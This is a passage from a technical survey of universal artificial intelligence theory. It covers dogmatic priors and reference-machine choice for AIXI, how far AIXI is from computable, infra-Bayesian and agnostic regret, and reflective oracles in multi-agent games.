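Symmetry also weakens the simplest kind of dogma. Suppose ξ is symmetric, and we mix the hell χ in equal parts with its mirror image, in which any departure from the policy π leads to reward 1 forever. The two make the same predictions as long as the agent follows π, so a departure is always worth about ½. An agent whose left arm gives a reward of 0.3 will therefore try the other arm.

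But a symmetric prior can still be dogmatic. In the following construction, which is elementary and unpublished, a new environment χ* copies ξ at the first step whatever the agent does, and afterwards for as long as it obeys π. The consequences of a later departure depend on the first reward:

- If the first reward was below ½, all further rewards are 0.
- If it was above ½, they are all 1.
- If it was exactly ½, they are all ½.

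Replacing every r with 1 − r swaps these rules with each other, so χ* is unchanged. The prior ½χ* + (ε/2)ξ is therefore symmetric, and a random policy scores ½. Yet if ε is 0.01 and the agent's first pull of the left arm gives a reward of 0.3, the agent becomes 99% sure that the right arm leads to hell, and it pulls the left arm forever.

### Several machines at once

A designer who cannot pick one natural machine might use several, such as machines based on Lisp, Prolog and BF. The optimistic agent described earlier can plan with one mixture for each machine, and it succeeds if, at every point after some time, at least one mixture is optimistic enough.

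The agent could instead average the mixtures into a single prior, but it can then behave differently. In the earlier bandit, the optimist tried the right arm because that arm was worth 0.5 under the ordinary prior. If an agent averages the ordinary and dogmatic priors equally, the right arm is worth only about 0.25, so the agent stays with the left arm, which is worth 0.3.

The comparison reverses when a button is fatal, and the averaging agent does better. If pressing the button is worth 0.9 under one of three machines and 0 under the other two, and a safe option is worth 0.8 under all three, the optimist presses the button and the averaging agent does not. Using several machines means the designer doesn't have to find the one right machine, but the designer still has to choose which machines to include and how to combine them. Agreement among the machines is also weak evidence that they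 are neutral, since the same human programmers' habits may have shaped all of them.

### Forcing Occam on the world

The proposals so far aim to choose a machine that we have reason to trust before any data arrive. *Intelligence as inference or forcing Occam on the world* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2014) accepts that the choice is arbitrary and proposes to learn the machine.

If Ockham's razor is the claim that the true hypothesis tends to be simple, it cannot hold on every machine. The string s is simple on only one of U_bad and U_nice, so the claim fits a world that produces s on one machine but not on the other. Sunehag and Hutter instead treat the razor as an instruction to find a machine on which the claim is true. They want both the actual environment and good policies to have short programs on that machine. The short environment program helps the agent to predict, and the short policy programs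 help it to find out what to do.

The search proceeds in rounds and generalises the principle behind Expectation-Maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting a model with hidden quantities. Expectation-Maximization alternates between estimating the hidden quantities from the current model and refitting the model to those estimates.

Such a procedure can shorten the programs for good policies. Suppose a bandit's left arm gives a reward of 0.3 and its right arm gives 0.9. The starting machine gives the policy "left" a weight of 0.9 and "right" a weight of 0.1, so the program for "right" is longer. In each round, we multiply each policy's weight by its value and rescale the weights to sum to 1. We then move to a machine whose program lengths match the new weights, so that a policy with weight w has a program of log₂(1/w) bits.

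| Round | Weight of "left" | Weight of "right" | Length of "right", in bits | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.84 |

The average value V of a policy drawn at random with these weights never falls. After a round, it equals the average of V² before the round divided by the average of V before the round. This is at least the old average of V, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. After enough rounds, the best policy is also the simplest one.

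### Is this circular?

The imperative itself is not circular, because it doesn't use simplicity as evidence for anything. It resembles the advice to choose a vocabulary with short expressions for the things we often need to say.

Choosing a reference machine by how briefly it describes a history risks being circular if we put no limit on the machines. For any history, there is a machine in the style of U_bad that reproduces it from a single bit but doesn't help predict what comes next. The search therefore needs a penalty for complicated machines, and that penalty depends on a starting machine U₀. A single history then gives no reason to switch from U₀, because describing the new machine and then the history on that machine takes at least as many bits as describing the history on U₀ directly.

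Switching to a new reference machine can be worthwhile when there are many tasks, because the length of its compiler is counted only once. If the compiler takes 1000 bits and the new machine shortens the description of each environment by 20 bits, the total savings match the compiler's length after 50 environments. From then on, each similar environment starts with about a million times the weight it would have had on the old machine. This assumes that future environments will resemble past ones, an inductive assumption that no choice of machine can justify.

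Learning the machine cannot replace exploration, because the data also have to include actions whose outcomes the candidate machines predict differently. In the table, we knew that the right arm paid 0.9. But an agent that has always followed π cannot use its history to choose between an ordinary machine and a dogmatic one, because the two priors agree about everything it has seen. If it departed from π once and was rewarded, the definition of χ implies that its history would be about 6.7 bits longer under the dogmatic prior than under the ordinary one, or 101 times less probable, with ε = 0.01 and the dogmatic prior's weights scaled to sum to 1.

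Other agents can supply the missing evidence. Evolution, one of the paper's keywords, might be an example. Many individuals tried many actions, some of them fatal, and the survivors' descendants could inherit a bias towards what worked. A designer could similarly use records from many agents in many environments, provided that some of them did things that the new agent's prior would discourage.

### Does the choice wash out?

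Many people who use the theory treat the choice of machine as harmless. *Law without law* (2017), which applies algorithmic probability to physics, fixes an arbitrary universal machine because any two give the same probabilities up to a constant factor. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) defines AIXI for "any reasonable U", but it also calls AIXI only "essentially" unique and lists the questions this raises among the open problems.

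Neth sets out the argument that the choice of machine is subjective but its effects disappear as data accumulate. By the invariance theorem, any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies and their predictions almost surely converge.

Predictions made with different reference machines eventually converge, but not by any particular time, so convergence doesn't settle what an observer should expect next. Suppose an observer has seen ten zeros. On a natural machine, "print zeros forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones forever". On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. The word alludes to Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, and an observer who uses the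 wrong language expects the next one to be blue.

Others, including Leike and Hutter, hold that convergence makes the choice harmless only for prediction, not for action. But four years earlier, Legg and Veness wrote that AIXI would score highly on any reference machine, assuming that agents may train on sampled environments before the test. The dogmatic prior casts doubt on this, because an agent that chooses its own actions during training may never take the ones it needs to learn about.

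The remaining position is that the choice is unavoidably subjective. Müller concludes that machine-dependence can never disappear completely, and Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory for the same reason. This will not trouble a subjective Bayesian, who regards every prior as someone's starting opinion. But accepting it means giving up the goal of a universal prior that everyone has reason to adopt.

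### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff priors are uncomputable, so nobody can use one exactly. Defenders usually reply that computable approximations exist. Neth uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 to show that this reply conflicts with the convergence defence, though each may be acceptable alone.

Every computable prior over infinite binary sequences gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Let p be such a prior, and let D be the sequence that begins with 0 and whose every later bit is 1 if p gives 1 a probability below ½ given the bits so far, and 0 otherwise. D is computable because p is. Each bit after the first has probability at most ½ under p, so the first n bits have probability at most 2^(−(n−1)), and the whole of D has probability zero.

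Another computable prior p′ may give D positive probability and rule out a different sequence, in which case the merging theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that if p gives positive probability to something that p′ rules out, then p also gives positive probability to the two priors moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

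Defenders of universal priors can have convergence only with a prior that no person or machine can compute. If they use a computable approximation instead, the difference between a natural and a gruesome machine may last forever, and they also have to choose a method of approximation.

Neth considers two responses to this problem. We could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. They would then converge, but they would all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, and a universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. Alternatively, we could say that an agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and that the agent uses approximations only to calculate. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have a prior that it cannot represent or act on.

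The dilemma concerns prediction, and accepting uncomputability is an even less attractive option for an agent that acts. A predictor that uses an uncomputable prior at least converges, but an agent with an exact universal prior has no corresponding convergence for its actions, because Leike and Hutter's results apply to AIXI itself and not just to approximations.

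## What if the true environment lies outside the prior, or the optimal policy cannot be computed?

The universal mixture ξ contains every computable environment, but no computer can plan with it exactly. To get a prior that a computer can handle, a designer has to leave out most of these environments, probably including the true one.

### How uncomputable is AIXI?

A program can approximate ξ's probabilities from below, but it cannot in general determine how much further its lower bounds will rise. An agent needs conditional probabilities, which are ratios of two such numbers, so its estimates can move in either direction. Suppose the lower bounds for the numerator and denominator are 0.02 and 0.10 after an hour, and 0.09 and 0.12 after a year. The estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.75, and it may fall later.

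A function is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of answers that converges to the right one, even if nothing shows how close it has come. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should meet this standard, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. They measure how far AIXI falls short with the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the help a program would need to solve them:

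- Δ1 problems are computable, so a program needs no help.
- Δ2 problems are limit computable. A program could solve them with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that tells whether any given program ever stops.
- Δ3 problems may need a stronger oracle, which also decides whether programs that use a halting oracle ever stop.
- Δ4 problems may need an oracle one step stronger again.

The table gives upper bounds for agents with discounted rewards and an infinite lifetime. Here, a policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best value after every history, not just at the first step.

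| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, whose probabilities sum to 1 | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| AIXI with the recursive value | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| AIXI with the iterative value | Δ4 | Δ3 |

Exact optimality costs one level because of ties, since better approximations never confirm that two actions have exactly the same value.

The two kinds of value differ when an environment can end. The recursive value, used in the earlier formula for AIXI, counts every reward the agent receives. The iterative value, originally used by Hutter for infinite lifetimes, counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives reward 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. An agent that maximises the iterative value takes the tiny reward. An agent that maximises the recursive value avoids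 this mistake, and an ε-optimal policy for the recursive value is limit computable.

No exactly optimal version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine defines the prior. If a program computed AIXI's policy, an environment μ could run that program and give reward 0 as long as the agent followed it, then reward 1 forever after the first departure. AIXI would never receive any reward in μ, so by merging, the value it expects would go to zero. But the posterior weight of μ never falls below its prior weight w(μ), as in Orseau's proof, so departing would always be worth at least w(μ) in the mixture. Departing would therefore eventually be better than following the policy, which contradicts the policy's optimality.

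Even a nearly optimal policy can be impossible to compute. Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture, similar to the dogmatic prior, for which every policy within 1/9 of optimal would solve the halting problem. One heavily weighted environment copies ξ until the observations are n − 1 ones followed by a zero. From then on, one action gives reward ½ at every step. The other gives reward 1 at every step if a certain program, numbered by n, halts, and otherwise ends the environment. The values of the two actions differ by at least ⅛, so a policy within 1/9 of optimal must pick the better one, and its choice reveals whether the program halts.

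### Is the optimal policy still simple?

Since no program computes AIXI's policy, the inequality K(π*ξ) ≤ K(ξ) + c does not apply to AIXI.

An ε-optimal policy is still simple in a weaker sense if we allow programs that revise their answers. The procedure that approximates such a policy in the limit is the same for every ξ. With γ fixed, a program of about K(ξ) + K(ε) bits therefore eventually settles, for each history, on an action that is good enough for ε-optimality. However, nobody watching the program can tell when it has settled.

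To get an ordinary policy, a designer could stop the program after N steps and use its current answer. This adds about K(N) bits to the description, a small number even for some enormous N, such as 10^(10^100). But for the mixture in the halting construction, no computable rule for choosing N from the history always gives a large enough N, because such a rule would make an ε-optimal policy computable. Also, no physical computer could carry out 10^(10^100) steps. A policy can therefore have a short description and still perform poorly or be impossible to run in practice. These are elementary observations, not published theorems.

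### A prior that a computer can plan with

Kosoy explains that a computer can typically approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour only if it can find, in a reasonable time, a near-optimal policy for each hypothesis in the prior. This usually requires hypotheses that are easy to simulate. An agent that is a small part of the real world cannot simulate all its people, weather and other computers, so such a prior gives the true environment ν weight zero. The Bayes-regret bound, which divides by w(ν), then gives no information.

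The agent can also lose an accurate estimate of its own policy's value, the one thing that dominance always provided. In an invented example, an agent presses one of two buttons at each step, and each button gives reward 1 with a fixed probability. A lamp occasionally flashes but has no effect on the rewards. The agent's prior gives equal weight to two hypotheses, A and B.

| | Reward probability, left | Reward probability, right | Probability of a flash |
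|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Hypothesis A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The first flash, which comes after 100 steps on average, refutes B. All the weight moves to A, and the agent presses the left button from then on. It always expects 0.6 per step and receives 0.4, because Bayes' rule can only move weight among the hypotheses in the class. The example has no traps, and the agent has unlimited data. A universal prior would also include the environment that combines A's lamp with B's buttons.

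### The search for a frugal universal prior

We still lack a prior broad enough to describe the structure of the real world but restricted enough for a computer to learn and plan with. Kosoy calls such a prior a "frugal universal prior". Computers can already approach Bayes-optimal behaviour for some priors, such as those over Markov decision processes with few states. But a world of 20 objects with 10 possible states each has 10²⁰ joint states, and planning time grows with the number of states.

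An obvious idea is to keep the universal prior but limit how long its programs can run. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, for example, gives less weight to slow programs. Kosoy says such limits typically make the agent computable but still far too slow to be practical.

The optimal policy can be hard to compute partly because there are so many programs to consider. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, so an agent can't test every program of that length even if each runs in a millisecond. Planning can also be much harder than simulation. Suppose an environment gives reward 1 if the agent enters a solution to a certain logic puzzle with 300 yes-or-no variables. A program can check an answer almost instantly, so a limit on the environment's running time doesn't exclude this environment, but no known method finds solutions quickly for all such puzzles.

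Kosoy suspects that time limits fail because they have nothing to do with how a program is built up from parts. A useful language for hypotheses would instead make clear which parts of the world the agent can plan for separately. One of her candidates builds large environments from small ones by placing parts that do not interact side by side and by combining processes that run on different time scales. A computer can find the optimal policy for such an environment in time polynomial in the length of its description. If the 20 objects do not interact, for example, the agent can plan with 20 × 10 = 200 local states instead of 10²⁰ joint ones. Real objects do interact, so it is unclear how much of the world such a language can describe.

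Kosoy also considers it plausible that deep learning algorithms already learn with something like a frugal universal prior. That would show such a prior exists, but no rigorous theory yet describes it.

Another of her proposals lets the agent hold beliefs about computations it has not run. "The world is a random draw from Solomonoff's prior" is then a short hypothesis, and the agent gradually works out its consequences by running programs and observing their outputs. If the world is computable, the agent can describe it exactly, apart from its uncertainty about computations. But the truth about all computations is uncomputable, so the agent's beliefs about them still can't include the whole truth.

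### Regret measured from the nearest hypothesis

If the true environment is not in the class, an agent might still do well when some hypothesis comes close to it. Learning theorists express this as an agnostic regret bound. For the total reward lost over T steps, it has the form

Reg(T) = o(T) + T · inf d(μ, ν), over every hypothesis μ in the class

where d is a measure of distance between environments and o(T) is a term that grows more slowly than T. In the long run, the agent loses at most the distance from the truth to the nearest hypothesis at each step. If the truth is in the class, this distance is zero and we get an ordinary regret bound. Kosoy notes that Zanette and colleagues proved a result of this kind for agents that estimate the values of actions without modelling the environment.

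According to Kosoy, Bayes-optimal planning doesn't seem to guarantee such a bound. The lamp example shows how it can fail. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments give to any event at one step. B is then 0.01 from the true environment, and A is 0.2 from it. Over a million steps, the bound would allow a loss of about 10,000, but the Bayesian agent loses about 200,000, because Bayes' rule eliminates B for a mistake that would have caused no loss and keeps A, whose mistake causes a loss of 0.2 at every step.

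An agnostic bound does not require the prior to contain the true environment, but it is useful only if some hypothesis in the prior is close to that environment under a distance that reflects what matters for reward. The o(T) term still requires an environment where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A hypothesis can avoid mistakes about the lamp by not specifying how the lamp behaves. In Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory, a hypothesis can be a set of environments rather than a single one. A policy's value under the hypothesis is its lowest value across the environments in the set, and the agent picks the policy that maximizes this value.

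Suppose hypothesis C contains every environment in which the left button gives reward with probability 0.4 and the right button with probability 0.6, whatever the lamp does. No pattern of flashes can refute C. The buttons' worst-case values are also 0.4 and 0.6, so an agent that has learned C presses the right button, which is also optimal in the true environment.

The condition on the prior is now much weaker, because the true environment only has to fit one of the partial descriptions. Infra-Bayesian regret compares the agent's reward with the highest worst-case value that any policy can achieve under that description. If the class is learnable, the agent eventually gets at least about that much, which can be far less than it could get in the true environment. If a third button gives reward with probability 0.9 but C doesn't specify its behaviour, the worst case for that button is 0, and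 the guarantee remains 0.6. Traps can still make a class of partial descriptions unlearnable.

Agnostic regret fits into the same framework. For each environment μ, Kosoy defines a hypothesis under which the value of a policy π is

min over μ′ of [V(π, μ′) + d(μ, μ′)]

Each hypothesis works as if an opponent could replace μ with any other environment μ′ but had to compensate the agent for the distance between the two. Learning these hypotheses is equivalent to learning the original class agnostically. The translation helps because infra-Bayesian theory has its own notion of Bayes-optimality, which does imply regret bounds.

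### What to make of missing probability

The universal mixture already contains incomplete descriptions, namely the semimeasures. Their missing probability is called the semimeasure loss. In their paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter compare the two readings of this loss mentioned earlier, death and ignorance. Under the ignorance reading, a semimeasure stands for the set of all complete probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as it does, and the agent plans for the worst case in this set.

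The choice can change which policy is best. One example uses unscaled rewards and weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on for successive steps. Action 1 always gives reward 1. Action 2 gives reward 2, but half of the probability is lost each time it is taken. No other rewards are possible.

| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Worst-case value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
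| Always action 2 | 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + …) = 2/3 | 1 + (¼ + 1/16 + …) = 4/3 |

The figure of 4/3 follows from their definitions. If the agent doesn't know what comes next, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step, so action 2 is better. If it instead treats the missing probability as death, action 1 is better.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the recursive value equals the worst-case value if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives 0 forever. AIXI's recursive value is therefore also a worst-case value. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, but they also say that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. If all rewards are negative, death becomes attractive to the agent, and they cite work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on the suicidal behaviour of such agents.

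They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, roughly one that depends very little on the distant future. They keep the usual universal prior and do not show that the resulting agent eventually acts well in the true environment.

### Learning the predictable part

A universal prior can sometimes predict part of a sequence that no program generates. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, restate a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. Suppose a program can recognise certain positions in a binary sequence and compute the bit at each one from the bits before it. The other bits may be arbitrary. If we rescale Solomonoff's predictions at every step so that they sum to 1, the probability of the correct bit at these positions converges to 1.

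Without the rescaling, this can fail even for a very simple pattern. There is a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, but the probability that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to the repetition does not converge to 1. It is still unknown whether the positive result extends to partly random bits.

The positive result holds even if the prior gives no weight to the true source of the whole sequence, but it covers only prediction. Wyeth and Hutter apply it to an agent by treating the arbitrary bits as actions and the predictable bits as percepts. Their agent, joint AIXI, models its own actions and percepts as a single sequence from the universal distribution. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world, although a real agent's decisions are part of the world it is trying to predict.

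Joint AIXI's actions are uncomputable, so the combined history can lie outside the class even when the environment is trivial. One example is the environment that returns each action as the next percept, which the ordinary mixture ξ dominates. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct percepts goes to zero, so the model doesn't dominate this environment. With rescaled predictions, however, the model learns every deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions the agent takes.

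These results prove nothing about how well joint AIXI acts. In the negative result, an adversary chooses the actions, and the agent might never choose such a sequence itself. Whether the agent behaves well in reasonable environments is an open question.

### Environments that contain other agents

Two AIXI agents that meet are in a similar position. Each is part of the other's environment, and neither is computable, so the usual theory does not put either agent's environment in that agent's class. We can't simply add the missing policies to the classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that if agent 2 takes agent 1's policy into account, agent 2's best policy may change to one that agent 1 has not considered, and so on.

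The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that same class. This matters for games between Bayes-optimal players. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if several such players repeat a known game forever, and each gives positive weight to the others' actual policies, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing policy alone.

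Small classes with this property are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives ¾ if both cooperate and ¼ if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 1 and the other receives 0. Each policy in the class cooperates until a fixed step or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. The Bayes-optimal reply also has this form, so it belongs to the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the Bayes-optimal reply may fall outside the class.

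Their solution for a large class uses a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that Kim and Lee also use. The oracle answers whether a machine T, given input x and access to the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If T always produces an output, the oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

Letting the oracle randomise avoids a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead gives each answer with probability ½, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the oracle is allowed to randomise in that case.

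The oracle also solves the problem with ties. To choose between actions a and b, the agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

½ + [V(a) − V(b)] / 2

where V(a) and V(b) are the best values after each action. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, and the agent takes a. At an exact tie the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal.

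Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use these tools to define a class of environments that contains every computable environment whose probabilities sum to 1, the mixture over the class, and environments inhabited by Bayes-optimal agents. If a machine might run forever without an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability, so no semimeasure loss remains. They also show that some reflective oracle is limit computable, using an algorithm that extends finite tables of approximate answers and backtracks whenever a table becomes inconsistent.

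### What the solution guarantees

The guarantees depend on whether the agents know the game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that Bayesian players eventually play almost as in an approximate Nash equilibrium when they know the repeated game, its rewards are computable, and they see each other's actions. They say that the 2016 paper did not fully prove this case and wrongly required each player to know that the others are Bayesian. The players need no added exploration. They may still have false beliefs about how others would react to moves that never occur, but knowing their own payoffs limits how bad they can expect the consequences to be.

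If the agents do not know the game, dogmatic priors can again prevent them from learning. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give the example of matching pennies, in which one agent wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. One agent repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds respectively. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but neither ever changes because each has a dogmatic prior for its own routine.

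Agents that use Thompson sampling do better. In any computable game, even one the agents don't know, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of the best response to the others converges to 1. The proof treats the other agents as part of each agent's environment and applies the earlier theorem on Thompson sampling. The prior's weights must sum to 1, because otherwise an agent's random draw might not produce any environment. As before, the agents may enter traps while they learn, and they may respond badly after histories that never occur.

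All of this assumes that the agents use the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist, and they can differ in how they answer at ties and in how they complete the outputs of machines that run forever. Kosoy objects that sharing one amounts to centrally designing all the agents to be compatible. Wyeth and colleagues also find the assumption hard to justify, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A lone agent does not have this problem, because its environment doesn't have to use the oracle.

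### Agents that predict themselves

Reflective oracles also help an agent that is uncertain about its own future behaviour. An agent called Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions, rather than searching through plans, and chooses the current action with the highest value given those predictions. For its beliefs to be consistent, its actual policy must belong to the class of policies it considers possible. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a suitable class exists if the agent uses a reflective oracle. They do not prove that Self-AIXI comes to act optimally. An earlier argument that it does depends on a further technical condition, and nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments satisfies it.

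*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds a theory on self-prediction. Its agents have a prior over universes that include both the agent and its surroundings. Unlike in the standard theory, an agent's own actions can be evidence about its environment, because another agent may run a similar program.

A preference for simplicity strengthens this connection. Describing two copies of a 1000-bit agent takes little more than 1000 bits, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2000. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

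This can change what the agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose an agent assigns probability q to its opponent making the same choice as it does. Its expected reward is then ¾q if it cooperates and ¼q + (1 − q) if it defects, so it cooperates if q is above 2/3. A classical player treats the opponent's choice as independent of its own, so it would defect in a single round whatever it expects the opponent to do.

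The paper proves that if the prior gives positive weight to the actual universe, the agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs. It shows that a prior can meet this condition by proving that a universal predictor exists that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Because the equilibrium is defined by the agents' own beliefs, it does not by itself rule out a dogmatic agent that correctly predicts everything it sees but wrongly expects everything it has not tried to go badly. The paper needs additional conditions to prove convergence to an equilibrium based on the true similarities between the agents.
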